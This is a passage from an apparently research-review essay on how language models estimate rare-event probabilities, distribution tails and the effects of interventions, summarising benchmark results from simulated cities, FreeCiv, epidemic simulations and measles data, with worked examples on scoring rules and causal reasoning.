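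The evidence from Micropolis is a little stronger. About 18% of all 3,000 questions would resolve yes in a typical replay. A forecaster who knew only this, and said 18% every time, would be calibrated overall and would score 0.214 excess bits on the rare events. Four models (Qwen3.5-Flash, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B) did worse even though they had a report on each city, so the choice of questions can't fully explain their scores.

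The other 20 models did better than that, but their scores don't show whether they exaggerate small risks or fail to recognise which risks are small. To find out, one would check each model's calibration on all 3,000 questions, grouping the questions by the model's forecast rather than by the true probability.

### Low forecasts that were too low

That check is also more useful to someone who has just received a low forecast and doesn't know the true probability. Lee and colleagues report a version of it for FreeCiv, where the error is in the opposite direction.

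Across 750 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%, the models gave 3,189 forecasts below 10%. These forecasts averaged 4.9%, but the events had an average true probability of 43.6%.

Selection exaggerates this result too. The set contains no events with a chance below 5%, so low forecasts in it were almost bound to be too low. But adding the rare events back doesn't remove the error. The 24 models made 7,200 forecasts on the 300 rare events. Even if all of these had been below 10%, the average true probability for all the low forecasts would still have been about 15%. Many of the 7,200 were higher, so the real average must be higher too. This average applies only to this mix of questions, and a set with many more rare events could lower it.

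The models also underestimated the probability of events that were almost certain. On 50 FreeCiv questions with true probabilities of at least 95%, every model scored worse than a forecaster who always said 50%.

Rare events got too much probability, and low forecasts were too low. A single forecaster can easily make both errors. Imagine that half of a set of events have a 2% chance and half have a 30% chance, and that a forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to say 5% or 35%. The 2% events get an average forecast of 20%, which is far too high. The events given a 5% forecast happen 16% of the time, so those forecasts are far too low. The FreeCiv models were not much better than the coin. Across the 750 questions, the correlation between their forecasts and the true probabilities was only 0.19.

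Evidence from real events is also mixed. On Prophet Arena, events to which o3 gave less than a 10% chance almost never happened, but o3 had news reports and market prices to work from. The overconfidence that Nel found tends to make low probabilities too low. Models' ranges also miss the true figure too often, leaving too little probability for surprising values. The upper ends of their ranges were also too low in FreeCiv. Models therefore seem to underestimate rare events most often when they have poor information or when nobody has named the surprising outcome.

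### Judging only the disasters that happened

Another mistake is to judge forecasts only by the disasters that occurred. Suppose a firm ships 1,000 software updates, each with a 1% chance of taking its site down, and 10 of them do. One forecaster correctly gave every update a 1% chance of an outage, while a second gave every update 50%. The second forecaster would look better if we checked only the 10 updates that caused outages.

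| Forecast for every update | Brier score on the 10 outages | Brier score on all 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second forecaster's score over all the updates is about 25 times worse than the first's, but a manager who reviews only the outages will conclude that the second was much better.

If people score forecasts only after a disaster, even with a proper scoring rule, a forecaster looks best by predicting disaster every time. In 2017, Sebastian Lerch and colleagues called this choice between being honest and looking good the forecaster's dilemma. An incident review has the same flaw if it retrieves an AI agent's risk estimates only for the actions that went wrong.

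Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting rare events by their frequency across all the replays, not by a single outcome, so the true probability still earns the best expected score on each question.

But a set made up only of rare events has the opposite weakness, because a forecaster who dismisses everything scores well on it. Given the average true probability of 1.5%, a forecaster who said 0.1% for all 940 Micropolis events would have scored between 0.04 and 0.07 excess bits, however the individual probabilities were spread. That would have beaten at least 20 of the 24 models. Such a forecaster would be useless, since it would also say 0.1% when a flood was likely. In FreeCiv, the nine models that beat the average from other games on rare events were the ones with the lowest forecasts overall, and their low forecasts made them score worse on the ordinary questions. A good score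 on rare events is therefore reassuring only if the model also gives high probabilities to likely events.

### One question or fifty

Models' estimates of rare events also depend on how many questions they answer at once. The main Micropolis test put 50 questions in each prompt. Lee and colleagues repeated part of it with eight models and five cities, varying the number of questions per prompt from 1 to 100.

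With one question per prompt, the average forecast for a rare event was 15.1 percentage points too high. It was 9.6 points too high with four questions and 7.2 with fifty. The scores improved from 0.241 excess bits with one question to 0.137 with four and 0.100 with fifty, but worsened to 0.134 with a hundred. The correlation between forecasts and true probabilities stayed between 0.60 and 0.65, so the models were about equally good at telling likely events from unlikely ones however many questions a prompt contained.

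This is the best evidence in the study that models overestimate the probability of rare events, at least when someone asks about one event by itself. The models, the events and the city reports were the same, so neither the choice of rare events nor the missing information can explain the difference. The finding also matters in practice because a person or an agent usually asks about one risk rather than fifty.

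Part of the effect comes from the prompt, which showed the required answer format with two example probabilities, 0.65 and 0.03. When GPT-5 Mini had only one question, it answered exactly 0.65 almost a quarter of the time. Leaving out every answer of 0.65 improved the single-question score from 0.241 to 0.208, so copying the example could explain some of the gap but not most of it.

A longer list may also help a model give consistent probabilities. The Micropolis list included questions about "at least one" earthquake and "two or more", and a model that sees both has a reason to give the second a lower probability. A model could also infer from the list that many of the events are unlikely, since they can hardly all happen soon.

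In FreeCiv, asking in groups also improved the average score on rare events, from 0.556 to 0.332 excess bits, but it lowered forecasts in general and made the scores on ordinary and near-certain events worse. The two FreeCiv runs differed in date and in other ways, so the grouping may not be the only cause. Still, asking for many probabilities at once isn't a safe remedy if it also lowers the estimates of serious, likely risks.

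### Why a model might exaggerate a rare event

Reporting bias may lead models to give rare events too much probability, because unusual events are over-represented in text. Suppose that a drug causes a dangerous reaction in 1 of every 1,000 patients, and that doctors write up half of the reactions but only 1 in 100 of the uneventful treatments. Every 100,000 patients will then produce 50 reports of a reaction and 999 reports of an uneventful treatment. A reader who only counts reports will put the risk at 4.8%, almost 50 times the true rate.

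A language model doesn't have to count in this way, because its training text also contains medical statistics, accident rates and insurance tables. Reporting bias can also make a risk look too small, because some failures go unreported. For example, a company that loses money on an embarrassing contract may hide the loss.

In FreeCiv, models scored better on civil wars than on any other type of rare event, with 0.06 excess bits. They scored worst, at 0.62, on questions about which form of government a civilisation would have on a given turn, and next worst, at 0.55, on peace treaties. For an event with a true chance of 2%, a forecast of about 9% would score 0.06 and a forecast of about 40% would score 0.62. If models mainly exaggerated dramatic events, we would expect them to do badly on civil wars, so these scores count against reporting bias as the main explanation for the FreeCiv results.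 However, a game is a poor test of what models have learned from the news.

Poor knowledge of the rules doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Lee and colleagues tested the models on 206 statements about how Micropolis works. Models that scored higher on this test also did better on rare events, but this link almost disappeared once they controlled for general capability. Claude Fable had the highest test score, yet five other models did better on rare events.

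A model may also give an event too much probability because the event is related to the topic. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 35 base models gave to pairs of sentences. In the hardest comparison, one sentence described something odd but possible, such as a car getting a parking ticket from an explorer. The other described something impossible but used a word related to the topic, such as the car getting the ticket from a brake. Every model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half of the time, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

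*Event knowledge in large language models* found a related weakness in five models from 2018 to 2023. They almost always gave a higher probability to a sentence describing a possible event (a teacher buying a laptop) than to one describing an impossible event (a laptop buying a teacher), but they less reliably ranked likely events above unlikely ones. If the same weakness affects stated probabilities, the words "nuclear plant" in a report could raise a model's estimate of a meltdown simply because the words "nuclear plant" and "meltdown" often appear together in text. But both studies measured the probability of sentences, and a chat model that reasons before it writes "2%" may not make the same mistake.

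Errors could also arise when a model turns a verbal judgement into a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability various words express, and compared their answers with people's answers in earlier studies. The models' numbers were generally higher. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 96%, compared with 85% for people, and they put "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% for people. A model that calls a meltdown "possible" and then converts that word into a number could therefore give one that is far too high. For "very likely" and "very unlikely" the totals were only 3 points apart, so a model that starts from "very unlikely" should make a much smaller error.

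The single-question results best fit the explanation that naming an event draws attention to it. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, describes this effect in people. It holds that people judge how likely an event is by how much support for its description comes to mind, and that a more detailed description brings more to mind. Someone might put the chance of a flight delay at 20%, but give 10% to a delay from bad weather, 10% to a technical fault, 8% to a missing crew member and 7% to any other cause. These add up to 35%, although together they describe the same delay.

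The same effect would explain why a model can give too much weight to a penalty clause when the question mentions it, but leave it out of its range of likely profits when the question doesn't. Petridis and colleagues mention the finding about people, but their experiment concerned probability words, so it doesn't test whether models behave this way. Researchers could test this directly in a simulated city by asking a model for the chance of any disaster within ten years, then asking in separate conversations about each possible combination, such as a flood alone, an earthquake alone or both together. The chances of these non-overlapping cases should add up to the first answer, and the replays would show which total was closer to the truth.

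## Are the far ends of a model's range in the right place?

A question about a named risk, such as a meltdown, specifies which extreme to consider, but a request for a range leaves the model to estimate how high a cost or a case count could go. Researchers tested such estimates in two studies from 2026, partly with the same historical measles records. In one study they traced bad forecasts to upper ends that were far too high, and in the other they found that most upper ends were too low. These findings can both be true because a few enormous overestimates can outweigh many ordinary underestimates in an average score.

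### Growth that speeds up and then breaks

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested about 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They gave each model the start of a series of numbers and asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a later value. They then compared each model's average CRPS, a score for the whole distribution, with its position on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A positive rank correlation means that more capable models forecast better, as they do on most tests.

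Some of the series came from a standard epidemic simulation, which splits a population of up to a million people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. The number of new infections each day is

β × S × I / N,

where N is the population and β measures how easily the disease spreads. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cuts β by 30% to 70%, and cases eventually fall. The models saw the first 60 days, as bare numbers with no hint of what they measured, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62.

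Recognising exponential growth could make a model's forecast worse. An epidemic that doubled every three days for 210 days would double 70 times, growing by a factor of about 10²¹. A model that spots the growth and extends it will set its upper quantiles absurdly high, and will be much further from the outcome than a model that misses the pattern and guesses something near the latest value.

As a control, Merrill and colleagues used series that grew in a straight line and then crashed. More capable models forecast these series better, even when the crash was permanent, so a crash alone doesn't cause the reversal. The researchers conclude that the reversal requires both faster-than-linear growth and a break. However, they didn't test accelerating growth that continues without a break, so the experiment doesn't show that a break is necessary.

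They found the same reversal in several sets of real data.

| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas from 2006 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles, 1,339 seasons in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
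| Recent US influenza, 50 regional seasons | +0.14 |

The influenza result is indistinguishable from zero, and so is a second result from older epidemics. Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues had named faster-than-linear growth with a possible break as the trigger, and they attribute the flu result to growth that wasn't explosive enough. The two results support their explanation over the idea that models are bad at disease data in general, although the test on older epidemics included only seven models.

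The researchers already knew that growth had broken in the COVID-19, house price and hyperinflation series they picked, so these tests can't show how often models fail this way. The measles data are a fairer test because they include every usable season from 1928 to 1962, but they aren't entirely fair. As Lee and colleagues later pointed out, the task keeps only outbreaks above a certain size and uses the complete season to place the forecast date before the peak, although a forecaster at the time could not have known when the peak would come.

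### Knowing what the numbers mean

Telling the models what they were forecasting helped in some cases. When the prompt named the country and the start date, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the episode made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize" through a currency reform, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times the eventual figure.

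Stating the limits of growth explicitly may help more. Lee and colleagues described a simulated epidemic in a region of 5,000 people and gave the models the disease's parameters as well as the case numbers. With that information, more capable models made better forecasts (correlation 0.75), but only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast that ran the standard epidemic equations forward from the reported figures.

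### Scale and post-training in one model family

Models from different developers differ in size, training data and much else, so a correlation across them can't show which difference matters. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared four versions of Llama 3.1, with 70 or 405 billion parameters and with or without post-training. Each version continued each of 100 simulated epidemics ten times, and the researchers computed the CRPS from those ten continuations. The table gives the scores at 210 days, in infections per day. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme tenth of the epidemics at each end.

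| Model | Median CRPS | Trimmed mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, base | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70B, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405B, base | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405B, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The last figure is more than four million times the number of people on Earth. Scale and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the two together made them worst. In the smaller model, post-training hardly changed the score on the typical epidemic but made it at least ten times worse on 41% of epidemics. In the larger model, that share was 63%. On series that grew in a straight line, all four versions had trimmed means between 5.8 and 7.3.

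Post-training here includes everything Meta did between the base model and the released chat model, so the experiment can't attribute the effect to any one step. The prompt was also a list of numbers for the model to continue, which is an odd task for a model trained to answer questions. The effect may differ in size when a model is asked for quantiles.

### Why a yes-or-no score hides the failure

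Suppose two forecasters predict the number of measles cases in a week. Each gives a 90% chance of 100 cases. The cautious forecaster puts the remaining 10% on 1,000 cases, and the wild one puts it on 1 million. There turn out to be 100 cases.

| Forecaster | Brier score for "more than 500 cases?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.01 | 9 |
| Wild | 0.01 | 9,999 |

Both forecasters gave a 10% chance of more than 500 cases, so they get the same score on that yes-or-no question. The CRPS adds up the penalties at every threshold, so the wild forecaster gets the same small penalty at each one up to a million.

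Merrill and colleagues found this in their data by scoring the same forecasts both ways. For quantities that can collapse in the strategy game FreeCiv, such as a civilisation's treasury, the correlation with capability was −0.51 by CRPS and +0.50 by a Brier score derived from the same quantiles. For measles at 16 weeks, they tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine but worse CRPS. Their worse CRPS must therefore come mostly from thresholds above that range, which few actual outcomes reached.

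Which score to trust depends on how the estimate will be used. A hospital that wants to know whether cases will exceed its 500 beds can use the more capable model's answer. Someone who orders vaccine in proportion to the model's upper estimate would at least need to check first that the estimate is smaller than the population.

### Upper quantiles that are usually too low

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues checked how often outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile of models' forecasts, which should happen at most 25% of the time if the forecasts are calibrated. They used 24 models and 300 numerical questions about FreeCiv, such as how many cities a civilisation would capture, and compared each forecast with 1,000 replays of the same saved game. Outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 55.8% of the time at 150 turns ahead, and between 59% and 69% of the time at shorter horizons.

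On the measles seasons, an average of 82.3% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile at 20 weeks, across 28 models. All 28 were above the 25% expected from calibrated forecasts. The average share was already 60% at two weeks. In a smaller set of seasons where Lee and colleagues could compare the two prompts, the share rose from 85.5% to 91.8% when the prompt identified the numbers as measles cases.

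The researchers were looking for a different pattern, lower quartiles that were too high, when they found this one. The effect is large enough that this isn't a reason to doubt it. Resampling the 35 measles years gives a 95% interval of 80% to 84%, far above 25%.

The error doesn't affect every quantity. In FreeCiv, only 8% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile for the number of wonders (special buildings) civilisations would complete, so those upper quartiles were too high. Lower ends can be wrong too. In the June version of the benchmark, Lee and colleagues reported that about half of treasury outcomes at the longest horizons fell below the 10th percentile. Models predicted that civilisations would keep getting richer and assigned far too little probability to their losing the money.

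### How both findings can hold

The measles results from the two studies complement each other. Merrill and colleagues report, in an appendix, how many outcomes fell below the median and the 90th percentile at 16 weeks. Lee and colleagues give the corresponding figure for the 75th percentile.

| Quantile given by the models | Outcomes that should lie above it | Measles outcomes above it |
|---|---|---|
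| Median | 50% | 90% |
| 75th percentile | 25% | 85% |
| 90th percentile | 10% | 79% |

The claim that upper ends are too high comes from data in which four in five outcomes were above the models' 90th percentile. More capable models placed that percentile higher, which brought it closer to calibration. They had better coverage than weaker models but worse CRPS.

The pinball loss, which scores a single quantile, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's 90th percentile is 200 cases too low in 79 seasons out of 100. Each case of shortfall adds 0.9 points to the loss, so those seasons add 79 × 0.9 × 200 = 14,220 points. A more capable model halves every shortfall, which removes 7,110 points. But in one of the other seasons it overshoots by a million cases, which adds 100,000 points at 0.1 points per case. Its total loss is about seven times as large, even though its 90th percentile was closer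 to the truth in 79 seasons.

This requires some very large overshoots, and there is good evidence of them. Five of the models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, while three older Mistral models averaged about 400 at 16 weeks. In the Llama experiment, a minority of epidemics produced most of the loss, as the gap between the medians and the trimmed means directly shows. To settle the matter for measles, one could rescore the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold overshoot gets the same penalty whatever the size of the outbreak.

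For measles, only about a fifth of seasons stayed below the models' 90th percentile. This contradicts part of Merrill and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the high upper ends help in rare severe seasons and hurt in the more common routine ones.

Whether capability makes these forecasts worse is also less certain. In FreeCiv, the May study found a correlation of −0.42 at 210 turns. The November study found +0.59 across its numerical questions, and the correlation was positive at every horizon. The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference. Treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games in the May study, and the November study had no questions about their future value. When Merrill and colleagues left treasuries out, the correlation for the remaining quantities that can collapse was −0.26, which could be due to chance. Users forecasting an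 ordinary growing quantity therefore have no good reason to prefer a weaker model. With any model, though, the stated upper end is likely to be too low and is occasionally absurd, so it is worth checking.

### Rare events in repeated rollouts

Rollouts are another way to look for extremes, but rare events need many of them. If an event has probability p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is

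1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Even if the rollouts are perfectly realistic, the chance that the 1-in-200 penalty clause appears at least once in 20 of them is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. If it appears once, the estimated probability is 1 in 20, which is ten times too high. Twenty rollouts can't produce any estimate between zero and 5%. Getting within 50% of the true value 95% of the time would take about 3,000 rollouts.

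Less extreme quantiles are hard too. There is a 36% chance that all 20 rollouts fall below the true 95th percentile.

Common settings can remove rare events altogether. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable next words, up to a total probability such as 90%. Suppose a rollout about the contract reaches a word where the story either continues normally, with a probability of 99.5%, or turns to the penalty, with 0.5%. Nucleus sampling at 90% always picks the normal continuation, so the penalty will never appear, however many rollouts one generates. Lowering the temperature, which makes probable words even more probable, has a milder effect. At a temperature of 0.8, the 0.5% becomes 0.13%, or about 1 in 750. Merrill and colleagues used both settings for Llama, and it still produced runaway epidemics.

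### Are a model's samples as varied as reality?

The frequencies in a model's samples may be wrong even when neither setting is used. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared text generated by models with their training data. In the training data of OLMo, an open model, 71% of two-word sequences were distinct. The share was 57% in text that OLMo generated by drawing each word from its unmodified probabilities, and 32% when it always took the most probable word.

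That measures wording, and rollouts could repeat phrases while still describing a realistic mix of events. Studies of random draws are more relevant. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly asked models for one number from a stated distribution. The collected numbers failed standard statistical tests against that distribution because the models favoured certain values.

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a test using a coin with the same odds as the penalty clause, landing heads 1 time in 200. When asked to flip it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, had a 67.8% probability of answering "heads". Yet the model understood distributions well enough to name the distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time for five of six common families. Larger models were no better at sampling, and the best change of prompt or settings removed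 only 19% of the error. Training the small model for the task lowered its probability of answering "heads" to 4.1%, still about eight times the correct 0.5%.

These errors may not carry over in full, because asking for a random draw is different from asking a model to continue a story about a contract. They also go in both directions. The coin came up heads far too often and Llama's epidemics were far too large, while OLMo's text was too uniform. The share of rollouts that contain an outage is therefore not a safe estimate of the outage's probability, and it isn't clear in advance which way to correct it. None of these studies compared the spread of a model's rollouts with the spread of real outcomes after an action. One could do this with the saved cities in Micropolis by comparing 1,000 written rollouts with 1,000 replays.

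### Reading quantiles from inside the model

Generating thousands of rollouts takes a lot of time and compute. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) estimated a model's distribution over the next number in a series with less compute. They trained a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict quantiles before the model generates any text. For Llama-2-7B, the probe's 90% intervals had about 91% coverage.

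That coverage looks much better than the coverage of the ranges that models write, but Piskorz and colleagues counted how many of the model's own samples fell inside the interval, not how many actual next values did. If a model's samples are all too low, a perfect probe will reproduce intervals that are too low and still have excellent coverage. The probe's central estimates, which they did compare with the actual next values, were about as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 samples. Using the probe therefore saves computation, but this comparison doesn't show whether the tails are realistic.

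The probe is also less useful for rare events. The most extreme quantiles it predicts are 2.5% and 97.5%, and it learned from 100 samples per series, which would usually miss a 1-in-200 event. It doesn't transfer reliably either. When the researchers trained it only on artificial series and tested it on real ones, its 90% intervals contained 68% of the model's samples.

### Checking a quantile against a direct answer

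A user who can't wait for outcomes can at least check whether a model's estimates are consistent. Suppose a model puts the 95th percentile of a repair bill at $80,000. If the user gives the same background in a new conversation and asks for the probability that the bill will exceed $80,000, the answer should be about 5%. The new conversation matters because a model that can see its earlier answer may work out the 5% from it. Asking about other amounts too, such as $60,000 and $120,000, makes the result less likely to depend on one suggestive number.

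There is some reason to expect an answer above 5%, because models tend to put upper quantiles too low and to give too much probability to unlikely events that a question names. If the model answers 15%, at least one of its two answers is wrong, but the gap doesn't show which.

The closest published test suggests that such gaps are common and vary greatly between models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model estimated a 40.0% chance of a fall of up to one standard deviation, a 38.3% chance of a rise of up to one, and an 81.7% chance of either, although the first two add up to 78.3%.

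Andrews and Sarkar treat each probability as the price of a bet and calculate the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model, using a set of bets called a Dutch book. The profit per dollar staked is also the smallest margin within which one could adjust every probability to make the whole set consistent. This margin averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Adding a relevant news headline to the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent.

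Small discrepancies in probability can matter more at the ends of a distribution than in the middle. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probability a model gives an event matches the one implied by its estimates for separate cases, such as the chance of a delay if it rains and if it doesn't. Two leading models were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average. A gap of that size hardly matters for an event with a 50% chance, but at the 95th percentile it is the difference between a 5% and a 7% risk, and it is four times the probability of a 1-in-200 loss.

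Large gaps are still a useful warning. In *Latent Coherence*, answers that disagreed strongly with their own breakdown had two to five times the error of consistent ones. Small gaps are less reassuring, because a model can make the same mistake twice. If it puts the 95th percentile of a measles outbreak at 300 cases a week and then gives a 5% chance of more than 300, it passes the test even if most such outbreaks reach 1,000.

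## Can models predict what an intervention will change?

Choosing an action requires knowing what it will change, and a forecast of what usually accompanies the action can be misleading. In tests using a strategy game, models mostly predicted the direction of a change better than chance but misjudged its size. On recent economics experiments, the newest models' estimates were much closer.

### Seeing a discount and giving one

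Suppose a company has 1,000 subscribers, 200 of whom are unhappy with the service. Staff offer discounts mostly to the unhappy subscribers, and they pick people at random within each group.

| Subscribers | Number | Cancel within a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy, discount | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| Unhappy, no discount | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Content, discount | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Content, no discount | 760 | 76 | 10% |

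A manager could ask three questions about a subscriber:

- How likely is she to cancel? In all, 163 of the 1,000 do, so the answer is 16.3%.
- How likely is she to cancel, given that she has a discount? Of the 200 with discounts, 67 cancel, which is 33.5%. Without a discount the figure is 12%.
- How likely is she to cancel if the company gives her a discount? If everyone had one, 40% of the 200 unhappy subscribers and 7.5% of the 800 content ones would cancel, which makes 140, or 14%. If nobody had one, 180 would cancel, or 18%.

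A manager who knows only that discounted subscribers cancel almost three times as often as others might end the discounts. Cancellations would then rise from 163 to 180. Giving everyone a discount would reduce cancellations to 140, although it might cost more than it saves.

The observed figures mislead because unhappiness is a common cause: it leads staff to offer discounts and it leads subscribers to cancel. Write X for the discount, Y for cancelling and z for the subscriber's mood. Then

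P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z),

where "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks a condition that someone brings about. Only the weights differ. Among subscribers with discounts 80% are unhappy, but among all subscribers only 20% are. The second formula gives the right answer only if z covers every common cause.

The word "if" can refer to observing something or to making it happen, and much of the text that models learn from describes things that occurred together without showing whether one caused the other. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* found that models overstate the effect of education on life satisfaction. In surveys, the link between the two is weak once income, health and marital status are taken into account, but public discussion treats education as a mark of success.

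Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. He also describes a possible way to get causal forecasts from conditional ones. The user asks for a separate forecast for each combination of background conditions, then compares the forecasts that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a model. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works. The conditions would have to exclude anything the action changes. For example, comparing only subscribers who pay the same bill would hide much of what a discount does.

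### Learning a fact in FreeCiv

Lee and colleagues also used FreeCiv to test how models revise a forecast after learning a new fact. A model read a report on a game saved at turn 60 and answered a question, such as whether Ghana and the Sammarinese would reach a cease-fire by turn 120. The researchers then told it one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that the Rhenish had gained at least four cities, and repeated the question. The true answer was the share of replays with a cease-fire, counting only replays in which the fact held. The researchers did not cause the Rhenish to gain cities, so this tests forecasts based on an observed condition rather than an intervention.

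Of the 400 pairs of question and fact, 185 had a fact that shifted the true probability by more than 5 percentage points. On these, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But across all 400 pairs, giving models the fact didn't make their forecasts more accurate on average. The excess Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and true probability, rose by an average of 0.002. It rose by 0.053 on the 56 pairs where the fact concerned the same quantity as the question, such as when a model was told that a civilisation had lost three cities and then had to forecast how many it would have later. On the other 344 pairs, it fell by 0.006.

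A model can adjust its estimate in the right direction and still end up further from the truth than if it had made no change. Suppose a fact raises the true probability from 30% to 40%. A model that raises its estimate from 30% to 60% would have been more accurate staying at 30%. Similarly, a model that started too high, at 55%, and moved to 60% would have been more accurate staying at 55%.

The baselines show where most of the error came from.

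| Forecast | What it draws on | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| True probability before the fact | The complete saved game, but not the fact | 0.015 |
| Base rate | The same question in the other seven games | 0.064 |
| Average model | A report on this game, and the fact | 0.119 |

No model beat the base rate, though the comparison is a little unfair because the base rate draws on the outcomes of similar games, which the models never saw. The first row is more informative because it shows that someone who ignored the fact but knew the true starting probability would have beaten every model. Most of the models' error was therefore there before they learned the fact, so the test measures their poor knowledge of FreeCiv more than how they reason from evidence.

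### Vaccinating a simulated region

To test forecasts about interventions, Lee and colleagues used Starsim, an epidemic simulator, to create four regions of 5,000 people. Language models received a report on each region, with the disease's parameters and the infections up to day 20, and forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. In separate prompts, the researchers told the models in one added sentence that on day 21 a vaccine would reach 25%, 50% or 90% of the population and cut the risk of infection per exposure by 95%. They ran each region forward from the same saved state 1,000 times at each vaccination level and 1,000 times without the vaccine.

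All 23 models that answered every vaccination question beat a baseline forecast, which was the spread of new infections in the other three regions without vaccination. This baseline was easy to beat because it used neither the vaccine nor the report, so a model could do better just by understanding the local epidemic. Its error score was 2.86, where lower is better. Even a perfect forecast of the unvaccinated epidemic would have scored 5.37 if reused for the vaccinated one. Of the 23 models, 22 beat their own no-vaccine forecasts reused in this way, which is better evidence that nearly all of them gained something from knowing about the vaccine.

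The standard epidemic equations are a harder baseline. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat them, even though the equations use only numbers printed in the report. The equations give a single figure with no range, which lowers their score, but that figure was always within 12% of the true median. The models therefore had enough information to do better, but it isn't clear whether they had enough in FreeCiv.

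Lee and colleagues give no equation forecast for the vaccinated regions, though a rough one is easy to make. In the region with the slowest spread, an infected person would infect 1.8 others if nobody were immune, and 91% of people were still susceptible on day 20. Vaccinating a share c of them multiplies the average risk by 1 − 0.95c, so each infected person goes on to infect about

1.8 × 0.91 × (1 − 0.95c)

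others. That is 1.25 at 25% coverage, 0.86 at 50% and 0.24 at 90%. An epidemic shrinks when the number is below 1, so the smallest campaign slows this one and the other two reverse it. Beating a forecast built on this calculation would be much better evidence that a model understands the vaccine.

Lee and colleagues point out that the scores measure the outcome under vaccination without isolating the vaccine's effect. A model that predicts 300 too many infections both with and without the vaccine gets the effect exactly right but scores badly.

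Two small sets of questions in their appendix come closer to testing whether models can predict the size of the effect. Models gave the probability that one region would have more total cases than another. In one set, a campaign covering 90% of the leading region reversed the order, while in the other, a campaign covering 10% to 20% did not. The table gives the error in excess bits, where always answering 50% would score about 1.

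| Model | Large campaign, order reverses | Small campaign, order stays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.628 | 0.161 |
| o4-mini | 0.052 | 1.077 |

Claude Sonnet 5 seems to have underrated the large campaign, and o4-mini seems to have overrated the small one. Each set has only eight questions, and Lee and colleagues leave both sets out of their main results because a simple rule solves each one. But the two rules are opposites, so a model needs some sense of the effect's size to do well on both sets.

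### CivWorldBench and its placebos

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, measured effects directly, in a modified version of FreeCiv. They took saved games and ran several copies of each. One copy continued unchanged, one received a real edit, and one received a placebo edit that should hardly matter. A real edit might raise a civilisation's aggression by 90 points, for example, and its placebo by 3. Eleven models forecast quantities such as military units or treasury with and without the edit, and the difference between a model's two median forecasts counted as its predicted effect. The main score is

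capture = 1 − Σ |predicted effect − true effect| / Σ |true effect|.

A perfect model has a capture score of 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. Suppose two edits have true effects of +10 and +5, and a model predicts +30 and +5. The model gets both directions right, but its capture score is 1 − 20/15, or −0.33.

In the main setting, ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, with 54% to 65% correct. All eleven had negative capture, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b, so assuming the edits had no effect would have been more accurate. Between 17% and 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice the true effect. Chance differences between runs limit the best attainable capture to about 0.39, but they don't explain the negative scores, because predicting no effect would still score zero.

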